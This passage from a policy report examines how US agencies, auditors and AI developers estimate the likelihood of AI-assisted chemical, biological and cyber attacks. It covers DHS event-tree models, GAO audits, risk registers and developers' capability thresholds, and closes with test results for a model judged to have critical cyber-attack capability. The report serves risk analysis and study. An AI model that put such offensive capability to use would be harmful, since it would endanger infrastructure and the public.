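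The report appears to contain no probability, risk score or estimate of losses. Axios, Defense One and FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describe its contents without mentioning any, and journalists would probably have reported an official figure for the chance of an AI-assisted attack. Callahan came closest to an estimate when she told Nover that any threat from weapons of mass destruction is "low probability, but high impact". The US intelligence scale does not include the term "low probability", which could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

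Officials also listed benefits. AI could improve disease surveillance and diagnostics, help investigators trace a chemical or biological agent to its source, and help inspectors monitor compliance with weapons treaties. Security staff were already using it to screen passengers and cargo. Some of these uses would make an attack less likely to succeed, and others would reduce deaths. Without estimates for both the dangers and the benefits, a reader can't tell whether DHS thought AI raised or lowered the total risk.

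### What DHS recommended, and what followed

FedScoop gives the fullest account of the recommendations, which Defense One's report supports on several points. The main ones were these:

- Agree criteria for keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases on which AI could train, and check the credentials of people who use high-risk scientific databases.
- Create standard questions for testing language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses".
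- Set up a common framework for testing models before release, including by third parties, and for reporting hazards afterwards.
- Develop "granular release practices" for the source code and weights of AI models, so that a developer could release some parts and withhold others.
- Increase oversight of remotely operated laboratories, and have sellers of high-risk tools and services check who their customers are.
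- Offer a "safe harbor" from prosecution to people who report vulnerabilities.
- Add AI-specific CBRN risks to the plan for carrying out the National Biodefense Strategy, and agree across agencies what information about AI and CBRN weapons to classify.

Any numbers in the proposed thresholds would have described a model's answers rather than the chance of an attack. FedScoop also found it unclear what the proposal would involve in practice.

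None of the recommendations was binding. A DHS spokesperson told Defense One that the office would try to carry them out through existing federal groups and would "integrate AI analysis into established threat and risk assessments". If officials did so, AI's contribution could have affected scores in other assessments without being listed separately, as in the UK.

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Officials could still consult the report for advice, but the order that had prompted it was no longer in force.

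The office that wrote the report has since closed as well. Coyle (2026) wrote in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a May post on a chemical security blog, that Congress had directed the closure through DHS's 2026 spending law. DHS moved the office's staff, money and duties to other parts of the department. For example, training went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and radiation detection at borders to the customs service. A civil service coordinator replaced the assistant secretary. Coyle thought that some moves made sense but that the work would have much less influence within DHS. It's unclear which part, if any, inherited the promise to include AI in existing risk assessments.

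### AI risk assessments for infrastructure

American policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as dams, energy and financial services, and gives each at least one lead agency. Biden's order required the lead agencies to assess the risks of AI in their sectors by 29 January 2024 and every year after. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections, a subsector of government facilities.

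The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates this work, gave the agencies three categories of risk: attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or operation of AI. Attacks using AI are AI-enabled misuse. Attacks on AI systems can also be misuse if the intruder turns the victim's AI against the victim, while design failures are accidents. A single AI risk score for the water sector would therefore have combined sabotage with malfunction, and measuring misuse would have required separate scores.

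In *Artificial Intelligence: DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, audited all 17 assessments. The GAO used federal guidance to choose six things that a sound assessment should contain, and validated the list with experts inside and outside the office. It counted an item as fully covered only if the assessment included every element of it.

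| What the assessment should contain | Fully covered | Remaining assessments |
|---|---|---|
| A documented method | 15 of 17 | 2 partly |
| Uses of AI in the sector | 17 of 17 | None |
| Potential risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 of 17 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| The level of risk, based on both likelihood and magnitude of harm | 0 of 17 | None measured both together |
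| Measures to reduce risk | 16 of 17 | 1 not at all |
| Links between those measures and particular risks | 0 of 17 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Most of the agencies described threats, vulnerabilities and possible effects, but only one assessment included the likelihood of a risk occurring. None combined likelihood and magnitude of harm into a level of risk. The auditors did not say which sectors or agencies particular findings referred to because the information could be sensitive, so the public doesn't know which assessment addressed likelihood or how.

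The missing likelihoods also made the rest of an assessment harder to use. Agencies proposed measures such as backup systems, "kill switches" for compromised AI, and tracking of training data. But most agencies did not connect these measures to particular risks, partly because they had not evaluated how large the risks were.

Suppose one AI-assisted attack would cost $10 billion and has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, while another would cost $500 million and has a 10% chance. Halving the chance of the first would save $5 million a year on average, and halving the chance of the second would save $25 million. An agency that knew only the cost of each attack would probably protect against the first, even if halving the chance of either attack cost the same.

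### How the GAO defined likelihood

The auditors took "likelihood of occurrence" to mean the probability that a threat is *capable* of exploiting a vulnerability. The UK register instead measures the chance that an attack happens at least once in two years. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a hostile group could break into a power company, but only a 5% chance that it will try this year. The auditors' measure gives 80%, while the UK measure, applied over one year, gives 4% (80% of 5%).

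The GAO came closer to the British meaning when it defined the *level* of risk, which depends on the probability that an event will occur as well as the harm. An agency that knew an attack was feasible would therefore still need to estimate attackers' intentions to say how probable it was. If some agencies reported feasibility and others reported probability, DHS could end up with 17 percentages that it could not rank.

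The audit also can't establish whether the agencies' judgements were right, because the auditors checked only whether each assessment had the necessary parts. An agency could have met all six criteria with poor estimates. The test was still useful, because an agency has to make an estimate before anyone can examine it.

### Why the agencies left it out, and attempts to correct the guidance

Agencies told the GAO that 90 days was too short to complete the assessments. They had less time in practice because CISA issued its template and guidance in November and December 2023, and the assessments were due at the end of January. Most agencies also said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that they lacked data on those uses and the risks. CISA officials said they had focused on identifying uses of AI and that historical data might remain limited.

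The guidance was also incomplete. Most agencies followed the department's template, which had no fields for likelihood, level of risk, or links between risks and protective measures. This largely explains why nearly all the assessments had the same omissions. The agencies therefore bear little of the blame, and the 90-day deadline was probably not the main cause.

CISA held two workshops in July 2024 and issued a new template in August. The template asked for specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and invited agencies to use percentages or rankings. The GAO found that it still did not fully address likelihood. A separate DHS framework in November covered impact but not likelihood. In December, the GAO recommended that DHS fill the remaining gaps and share the improved guidance with all the lead agencies. DHS agreed and said it would do so by 31 March 2025, two months after the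 agencies were due to submit their second round of assessments.

Trump rescinded the order about ten days before that round was due, which ended its requirement for annual assessments. In March 2025 he ordered a review of preparedness policy, and DHS paused implementing a 2024 presidential memorandum on protecting infrastructure. As of February 2026, the GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with completion expected on 31 March 2027, so agencies may not have complete instructions for assessing the likelihood of AI risks until three years after the first assessments.

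### RAND's study of global catastrophes

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate a much broader assessment, covering catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The department and FEMA asked a research centre that the think tank RAND operates for the department to do the work. RAND (2024) examined AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid and severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes.

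Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* quotes the law's definition of existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction. A global catastrophic risk involves events serious enough to significantly harm civilisation or set it back. A chemical attack that killed 2,000 people would get the highest impact score on the UK register but fall far short of either definition. RAND's conclusions about AI therefore can't show how likely such an attack is.

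RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the coming decade, while the risks from supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets would stay constant. These conclusions describe trends and don't show how large the risks are.

The researchers considered ways AI could contribute to catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, the disruption of infrastructure and government, and people losing control of their future. They discussed uncertainty and timing separately. Studying AI through these different catastrophes is sensible because it shows how AI could worsen existing dangers. It also makes a single probability for AI difficult to use, because a pandemic that someone started with AI's help would count as both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic.

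Estimating likelihood also poses a different problem for each of the six. Geologists can date past eruptions and astronomers can count the objects that cross the Earth's orbit, so both can calculate long-run frequencies. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, and the systems of 20 years from now may have little in common with those of 2024. A 30-year period gives planners time to prepare, but it makes the AI estimate depend heavily on technology that nobody can yet test.

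### The National Academies on AI and cyber attacks

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) covers AI as a tool for attackers, a tool for defenders and a target. The National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government on science, convened a group of experts for the study, and a private family fund paid for it. The group aimed to inform decisions quickly and made no formal recommendations.

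The experts found that AI's cyber abilities were advancing faster than people's ability to measure them. No widely accepted framework existed for evaluating how well AI systems carry out cyber attacks or defence, or for tracking their progress. Generative AI also lacks clear guarantees about its behaviour. The same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so its ability has to be described as a probability. The experts said this uncertainty limits how well policymakers can match their response to the danger.

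These are difficulties in measuring capability, which is only one part of the likelihood of an attack. The instructions for the study also refer to a "current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity" in general. If analysts can't measure the risk of ordinary cyber attacks well, better tests of AI models won't be enough to show how much AI adds to that risk.

In their summary, the National Academies still made an overall judgement that advances in AI were likely to favour attackers in the near term, though they attached no percentage to "likely" and gave no date for "near term". They reasoned that attackers can use AI to combine steps and work faster, whereas defenders must check alerts, coordinate teams and repair systems without breaking them. In the longer term, defenders could gain the advantage by using AI to look for weaknesses and fix them continuously. Like the NCSC in its forecasts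 of trends, the National Academies gave the direction of the change but did not estimate its size.

The AI Security Institute and AI developers publish test results, but they have no common framework. Two laboratories can get different results from the same model by using different tasks, tools or numbers of attempts.

### Are words enough?

The shortage of data is a real obstacle. If the yearly chance of an AI-assisted CBRN attack were 63%, there would still be about a 5% chance of three years passing without one (0.37³). By the usual 95% standard, three years without an attack would therefore rule out only yearly chances above 63%. Almost everyone would consider that limit far too high, but they would be relying on knowledge of terrorists, laboratories and weapons rather than on counts of past attacks.

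Experts can use the same knowledge to give a range of probabilities. If their estimates of the yearly chance of an attack ran from 0.01% to 3%, officials could publish both figures. Readers would learn that the experts considered an attack unlikely in any one year and that the highest estimate was 300 times the lowest. A phrase such as "could increase the likelihood" hides that disagreement. US agencies had also built numerical models of terrorism risk years before DHS wrote about AI, despite the shortage of attacks.

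Secrecy justifies leaving out details more than it justifies leaving out a likelihood range. Callahan told Nover that she didn't want to "give away too many secrets" about where the threats were, and explaining why one type of weapon had a high probability could reveal intelligence or point attackers towards an easier method. But the UK publishes a likelihood of 1% to 5% over two years for larger-scale CBRN attacks without revealing the scenarios behind it. DHS could have published an equally broad range for all AI-assisted chemical and biological attacks and kept the separate figures secret.

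False precision is most dangerous when officials publish a single number. Readers may remember "2%" and forget that the evidence also allowed 0.1% or 10%, and a minister might use the number to justify a decision that the evidence doesn't support. Describing the risk in words is safer, and is enough to assess some of the DHS recommendations. For example, a safe harbor for people who report vulnerabilities costs little and would help against accidents too, so it makes sense at almost any level of risk.

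Other recommendations involve a sacrifice. Keeping sensitive data out of public databases could slow the development of medicines, so officials have to decide whether the extra safety is worth it. They can do this without a precise probability. Suppose that the restriction costs $50 million a year in lost research, that an attack would cost $100 billion, and that the restriction would prevent half of the attacks that AI makes possible. It breaks even at a yearly added risk *p*, where:

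0.5 × *p* × $100 billion = $50 million, so *p* = 0.1%

Officials would only need to judge whether AI adds more or less than 0.1% a year to the chance of such an attack. They might still disagree, but about a question that affects the decision. The 2024 report's published language does not help them answer it.

Qualitative reports also leave the next team without a baseline. DHS didn't publish a level of risk in 2024, so an official in 2026 can't tell how far new models have raised it or safeguards have reduced it. This matters more now that the department has broken up the office and dispersed the people who could have explained what they meant. A recorded range, with the reasons for it, would have been much easier to pass on than their unwritten judgments.

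On balance, the shortage of data justifies wide ranges and low confidence, but not giving no estimate at all. A classified version of the report, or the Energy Department's study, may contain one. If so, only government officials could later check whether it was accurate.

### Federal plans for numbers

The Trump administration started the preparedness review with an order, the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), which also told officials to develop a National Risk Register within 240 days, or by about mid-November 2025. The register is supposed to quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure, related systems and their users, partly to inform the intelligence agencies. The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June 2026, still described implementing the register as a future task.

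Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. Developers can volunteer to let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service warns that this voluntary process could leave gaps if large developers refuse to take part or the review is too short to find the risks. None of the nine tasks in its summary of the order concerns CBRN weapons. The benchmark could give assessors better evidence of attackers' capability, but not of their intent.

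A bill that passed the House of Representatives would require DHS to assess every year the threat from terrorist organisations that use generative AI. According to LegiScan's *US HB1736* (2025), the bill reached a Senate committee on 20 November 2025 and was still there in September 2026. Senators Scott of Florida and Lummis introduced a Senate version in June 2026. The stated purpose of that version, the U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), is to assess threats from "the use of generative artificial intelligence for terrorism", which seems to cover individuals acting alone as well as organisations. Including lone attackers is important because help from AI could matter most to someone without expert colleagues. Neither bill's stated purpose calls for a probability, so DHS might be able to comply each year with a report that describes the threat only in words.

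The National Risk Register is more likely to produce figures, but it may not cover the gravest AI-assisted attacks. It focuses on infrastructure, and a pathogen released in a crowd would harm people without attacking a power station or a water plant. The White House also says in the resilience strategy that it will base its numbers on "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The UK's older guide set a numerical threshold for excluding scenarios. Without such a threshold, American officials could exclude an AI-assisted biological attack as speculative before anyone had estimated its likelihood.

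## US government models that put numbers on terrorism risk

DHS's 2024 report on how AI might help people make chemical and biological weapons described the risk only in words, although the department had been calculating the risk of biological attacks since 2006. That year, its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment ranked 28 biological agents by how many people terrorists could be expected to kill with each. The department later combined this model with similar ones for chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks in an Integrated Terrorism Risk Assessment. In 2011 it used results from the combined model in a Strategic National Risk Assessment, which also covered hazards such as floods and earthquakes.

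DHS classified nearly all the results. The public can study how officials calculated the risk of a CBRN attack, but can't see the answers.

### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

The fullest public account of the 2006 model is *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 review that DHS commissioned from the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. A 2004 presidential directive required an assessment of biological threats every two years. According to an interim review by the council, DHS completed the first on 31 January 2006 and issued its report that October.

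DHS took its method, probabilistic risk assessment, from nuclear engineers, who use it to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. The method uses an event tree, which breaks an event into successive steps, each with several possible outcomes. Every route through the tree is a scenario, and analysts find its probability by multiplying the probabilities of the outcomes along it.

The DHS tree had 17 stages in chronological order. The first was how often terrorists would try to attack. Later stages covered their choice of target and agent, and how they obtained, produced and transported the agent. The authorities had a chance to stop the attack at four stages, and to detect it and respond at the final stage of the tree.

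A complete tree for one agent could have up to 350 million routes and would need at least 5,448 separate probabilities. Many routes ended early because the group failed or the authorities caught it, so the trees that DHS reported had between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios.

DHS couldn't derive thousands of probabilities from past attacks, so it used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining them from specialists. For each outcome, a group of experts agreed on an expected probability and indicated how uncertain it was, for example by giving a low and a high value. Most of the experts worked for the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, although DHS said intelligence analysts had supplied the judgements about terrorists' behaviour. A computer then drew 500 sets of probabilities from the experts' ranges and solved the tree for each set. Separate models estimated the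 deaths.

A typical scenario for a given agent had a probability of around one in 10 billion and could kill tens of thousands of people. One that killed 20,000 would add 0.000002 expected deaths to the agent's risk, which was the sum of the contributions from all its scenarios. Nobody could check such a small probability against experience, so the accuracy of the result depended on the experts' judgements about each step.

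### An event tree with four steps

A much smaller tree is enough to show how AI could affect the result. Nonprofit researchers use trees of similar form for AI misuse. The figures here are invented and apply to one hypothetical group over one year:

- Intent: there is a 20% chance that the group decides to attack.
- Acquisition: if it decides to attack, there is a 10% chance that it obtains a weapon.
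- Success: if it obtains a weapon, there is a 30% chance that it can make the attack work.
- Escape from detection: if it can make the attack work, there is a 50% chance that the authorities fail to stop it.

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3%

Out of 1,000 such groups, 200 would decide to attack, 20 of those would obtain a weapon, 6 could make it work and 3 would escape detection. Each percentage applies only to groups that got past the previous step.

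Now suppose that AI doubles the chance of acquisition to 20%. The total also doubles, to 0.6%, but only if the other three percentages stay the same. They may not:

| Effect of AI | Intent | Acquisition | Success | Escape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Acquisition becomes easier | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.6% |
| Acquisition becomes easier, but the authorities catch more groups | 20% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 0.3% |
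| Acquisition becomes easier, but the extra groups are less skilled | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Acquisition becomes easier, and this persuades more groups to try | 40% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.2% |

In the fourth row, the groups that needed AI to obtain a weapon have only a 10% chance of making it work, which reduces the average chance of success to 20%. An experiment showing that AI doubles people's success at obtaining a weapon would support only the change in the acquisition column.

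The number of groups also matters. If ten groups each have an independent 0.3% chance of carrying out an attack in a year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 3%. Doubling each group's chance raises this to 5.8%. If AI also increases the number of groups from ten to twenty, it rises to about 11%, nearly four times the original chance.

### A ranking without totals

DHS reported its 2006 results as shares of the total risk, not as expected deaths. It divided each agent's average risk by the total for all 28 agents, so the shares added up to 1. The National Research Council's committee objected that this hid the size of the risk.

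Suppose three agents are expected to cause 60, 30 and 10 deaths a year, so their shares of the total are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If AI doubled the risk from all three, expected deaths would rise from 100 to 200 a year but the shares would stay the same. The committee gave a similar example for defences, in which better detection and quarantine cut the expected harm from every agent to a third of its previous level but left the published shares unchanged. It called the results "essentially useless" for further analysis, especially for deciding how to reduce risk.

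DHS (2008) replied that the White House and the department's own officials had asked for relative risk, and that removing the last step of the calculation would take the "push of a button". A ranking is enough for choosing which of several vaccines to develop first, but not for deciding whether to spend more on vaccines and less on flood defences. It would reflect AI's help to attackers only if that help increased the risk from some agents more than others.

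### Attackers who choose and adapt

The National Research Council committee mainly criticised the probabilities assigned to terrorists' decisions. It argued that because attackers adapt to defences (a point Swiss officials also make), the chance of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

Another invented example shows how fixed probabilities can mislead. Experts think that terrorists who attack have an 80% chance of using agent A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 20% chance of using agent B, which would kill 800. The expected toll of an attack is:

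0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 800 = 960 deaths

The government then buys a treatment that cuts deaths from agent A to 100. If the probabilities stay the same, the expected toll falls by 75%, to 240. But if the terrorists learn about the treatment and switch to agent B, the toll is 800, a fall of only 17%, so the model would have greatly exaggerated the treatment's value.

AI could cause the same kind of error. The experts may have given agent B a low probability because few groups could produce it. If AI made production easier, some groups would probably switch to agent B. Analysts who updated the production step but left the probability of choosing agent B at 20% would underestimate the new risk.

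The concern applied to the real model because its results depended heavily on such choices. In the model, there was an 80% probability that terrorists would select one of three agents out of the 28. The committee also pointed out that the model's probability of terrorists choosing an agent would stay the same even if scientists discovered that the agent was much more or less harmful than they had thought.

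In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of its review, the committee offered three alternatives:

- A decision tree. Analysts keep probabilities for things that attackers can't control, such as whether the authorities catch them. At each point where the attackers have a choice, the model selects the option that would do the most expected damage.
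- An optimisation model with three moves. The government chooses defences within a budget, the attackers see them and choose the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the harm with what it has already bought. The calculation finds the defences that make the worst attack as mild as possible.
- A game-theory model. Both sides choose strategies, and the model allows for the uncertain consequences of each combination.

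The committee also suggested red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. This can reveal weaknesses planners have missed, but it doesn't directly show which defence deserves more money. The committee accepted that perhaps none of its three models would be a complete solution alone.

A national risk register estimates how likely an attack is, but none of the three is designed to do that. The committee recommended removing the stage that estimated how often terrorists would attack. Its approach estimates how bad an attack could be if capable terrorists made good choices. This conditional estimate is useful for selecting defences, but to get an overall likelihood, officials would still need someone to judge how often terrorists will try.

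### The department's defence

DHS said in a detailed response to a draft of the review that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' goals and reasoning when they gave their probabilities, so the model already reflected intelligent attackers. It also consulted outside risk experts and reported that they disagreed about whether fixed probabilities were suitable for terrorism. The committee's interim review had called the method "adequate but incomplete", and DHS couldn't see what had since justified a recommendation not to use the model.

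DHS argued that the committee's decision tree and optimisation model were unrealistic because they assumed terrorists knew too much. A biological attack involves many complicated steps, and even the US government, with its advanced modelling, can't always predict the consequences. Analysts would need to know what damage the terrorists *believed* each option would do, and DHS had no such data.

Each side was right about a different use of the model. An experienced analyst can allow for terrorists' reactions when estimating risk, but the resulting probability applies only to today's attackers and defences. To test a new defence, or a new AI system that attackers might use, analysts would have to ask the experts again or model the attackers' response. Assuming that attackers always find the most damaging option probably overstates the harm, as DHS said, but the assumption would become more realistic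 if AI gave attackers better advice.

The two sides also argued about the mathematics. DHS had tried to calculate how many attacks a group would carry out before the authorities stopped it. If each further attack has a chance *s* of succeeding, the correct expected total, including the first attack, is:

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

At *s* = 0.9, the correct answer is 10. The original DHS formula gave 1.25, and a corrected version gave 91. DHS admitted the mistake but said it had no effect on the published ranking, because it changed only the frequency of attacks. That defence holds for relative risk, but an estimate of the actual number of attacks or deaths would have needed the correct formula.

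The committee also thought DHS should ask experts for one probability at each step instead of a range, because the average result would be the same. DHS wanted the ranges so that leaders could see how uncertain the ranking was. Keeping the ranges also makes sense for AI, because multiplying the averages for several steps gives the right overall average only if the uncertainties about those steps are unrelated, and uncertainty about AI could affect many steps at once.

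Suppose that two steps each have a 10% chance of success if AI turns out to be weak and a 50% chance if it turns out to be strong, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. The average for each step is 30%, and 30% × 30% = 9%. But both steps will be easy or both will be hard, so the correct average is:

(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 2 = 13%

The committee advised DHS not to base decisions on the model until it had corrected the deficiencies. In *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), DHS said it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in future editions. It kept the event tree, added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture for the 2008 edition, and planned, from 2009, to explore other ways of modelling decisions.

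### The combined model and the 2011 national assessment

A second presidential directive, in 2007, required DHS to produce an assessment covering all CBRN threats by June 2008 and to update it at least every two years. DHS produced the Integrated Terrorism Risk Assessment in response. Public information about it is limited, but the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a working draft preserved in a private archive, describes the 2011 edition. DHS combined its biological, chemical and radiological/nuclear assessments, which all used probabilistic risk assessment. Officials could then extract results for particular agents, targets or sizes of attack.

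The DHS report *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) publicly summarizes the broader assessment that used those results. It covers 23 types of event: nine natural hazards, four kinds of accident and ten kinds of attack. Two of the attacks are cyber and five are CBRN. For the CBRN attacks, officials took the likelihoods and the estimates of deaths, injuries and economic losses from the combined model.

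Unlike the 2006 ranking, the 2011 assessment expressed likelihood as the number of events per year. Where there was enough information, officials gave a best estimate with a low and a high figure. They assessed six kinds of harm separately, because they saw no workable way to combine them in one score:

- deaths
- injuries and illnesses
- direct economic costs
- social displacement
- psychological distress
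- environmental impact

A yearly frequency can be converted into the kind of likelihood used in the UK register. If an attack happened on average 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years, the chance of at least one in two years would be:

1 − e^(−0.02 × 2) = 3.9%

That would score 3 on the UK scale. But if the low estimate were a tenth of this frequency and the high estimate ten times as large, the two-year chance would run from 0.4% to 33%, which covers four of the five UK scores. DHS designed its assessment for rough comparisons, "within an order of magnitude", and reported only the differences in risk that were significant given the uncertainty. If AI doubled the frequency of an attack, the change could easily be too small to count as significant.

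The CBRN frequencies also counted only attacks in which terrorists released the agent or set off the device. If AI led many more people to try and fail, police would have more work but the frequency would stay the same. Officials acknowledged that they hadn't modelled how terrorists change tactics in response to defences, three years after the National Research Council made this omission its main criticism.

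The public summary lists the events and explains the method, but it contains no frequency for any attack. Its main finding on CBRN terrorism is that terrorist groups "may seek to acquire, build, and use weapons of mass destruction". The 2015 draft lists the figures taken from the combined model as classified SECRET//NOFORN, which means officials can't share them with foreign governments. Officials had produced estimates by 2011, so a decision to keep them secret is at least part of the reason there is no public American figure like the UK's for larger-scale CBRN attacks.

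### How officials used the models, and what came next

DHS spent at least $70 million on more than 20 CBRN risk assessments between 2004 and January 2012, according to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012). The assessments had limited influence on planning. GAO found that DHS had used them directly in 2 of its 12 CBRN response plans and as background for another 7. Planners for the two plans considered the assessments more accurate than earlier assumptions.

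GAO recommended clearer guidance on when to use the assessments. In April 2016, DHS officials told GAO that they had put this guidance on hold indefinitely. They were considering a set of tools called the CBRN Mitigation Optimization and Net Assessment, or MONA, to help officials apply the risk assessments to decisions. MONA would have supplemented the existing models.

GAO later found that DHS's biodefence laboratory based its research programme mainly on the bioterrorism model's results and the gaps in knowledge it had exposed. Uncertain probabilities can be useful for planning research even if nobody trusts the final risk estimate, because they show which experiment would reduce the uncertainty most.

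Officials worked on a revision of the Strategic National Risk Assessment in 2015. The unfinished National Risk Register that President Trump ordered in 2025 is the closest to it in purpose.

The 2006 event tree has no separate stage for AI, and AI isn't among the 23 events in the 2011 assessment. Both are much older than today's AI systems. Officials could include AI without redesigning the tree by asking experts for new probabilities at the steps where it might help attackers or defenders, then running the calculation again. DHS said in 2008 that solving the event tree took only minutes, so most of the effort would go into getting good judgements from the experts and estimating the consequences.

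DHS promised in 2024 to include AI in its existing risk assessments. That promise could cover the terrorism models, but it doesn't commit the department to changing them. The public documents on the 2006 and 2011 models don't show whether officials have since added AI to the classified versions.

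## Developers' findings on dangerous capabilities

An official who updates a terrorism model for AI needs to know how much the newest AI systems help attackers at each stage of an attack. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that build these systems. A developer tests a system on tasks related to weapons or hacking, compares the results with a capability threshold, and decides which safeguards to apply. This process assesses what the system can do and does not require the developer to estimate how likely anyone is to attack.

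### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", so OpenAI promises to have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and needs safeguards during development.

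| Level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Removes obstacles to hacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |

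Under OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The UK register's top band for economic cost starts at tens of billions of pounds, so OpenAI's economic minimum is roughly ten times higher. A cyber attack that cost £20 billion would be catastrophic on the register but too small to meet OpenAI's definition. A model below the High threshold could therefore still help with attacks that the register covers, although OpenAI says its safeguards address many lesser harms too.

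For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots. That baseline is suitable for estimating how much AI as a whole adds to the risk, but not how much one new model adds. Suppose novices have a 1% chance of making a weapon with 2021 tools, a 4% chance with the AI models already on the market, and a 5% chance with a new one. Success is five times as likely with the new model as with 2021 tools, but the new model accounts for only one of the four percentage points of increase. An assessor who treated each company's finding as a separate increase in risk would count most of the help several times.

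OpenAI may relax its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

OpenAI has no High or Critical level for radiological and nuclear weapons, because it says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It uses biological tests as its indicator for chemical weapons. The UK register's CBRN scores combine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so an OpenAI finding is direct evidence about only the biological part.

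### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, and Google DeepMind's levels

Anthropic also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, a CB-1 model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which is not defined by a number of deaths.

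Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, in May 2026. The old description referred to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under the new one, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, which summarises a passage in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic called this a clarification rather than a change of substance. But a model that greatly speeds up a team of experts without replacing the best of them might have met the old description and would not meet the new one. Findings from before and after the change may therefore not be directly comparable.

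CB-1 and High are similar because both concern novices and known weapons. The upper levels differ more. A model that could produce a *known* biological agent without human intervention would be Critical at OpenAI, but it would seemingly not reach CB-2, because the weapon would not be new.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and reserves them for threats that need its strictest governance and safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). The misuse chapter of its *Frontier Safety Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, as well as cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. In April 2026, the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but found that the company still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

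### Why OpenAI designated Astra as Critical

On 1 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold for cyber attacks. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any category. OpenAI released it two days later. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show a large improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

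| Test | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into software similar to that in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 targets | 1 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 challenges | 34 of 226 |
| Completing long attack scenarios at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

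Irregular, an AI security company, ran the last two tests, and OpenAI ran the others.

Astra also scored 100% on a public test of turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded with a different one that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built another test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

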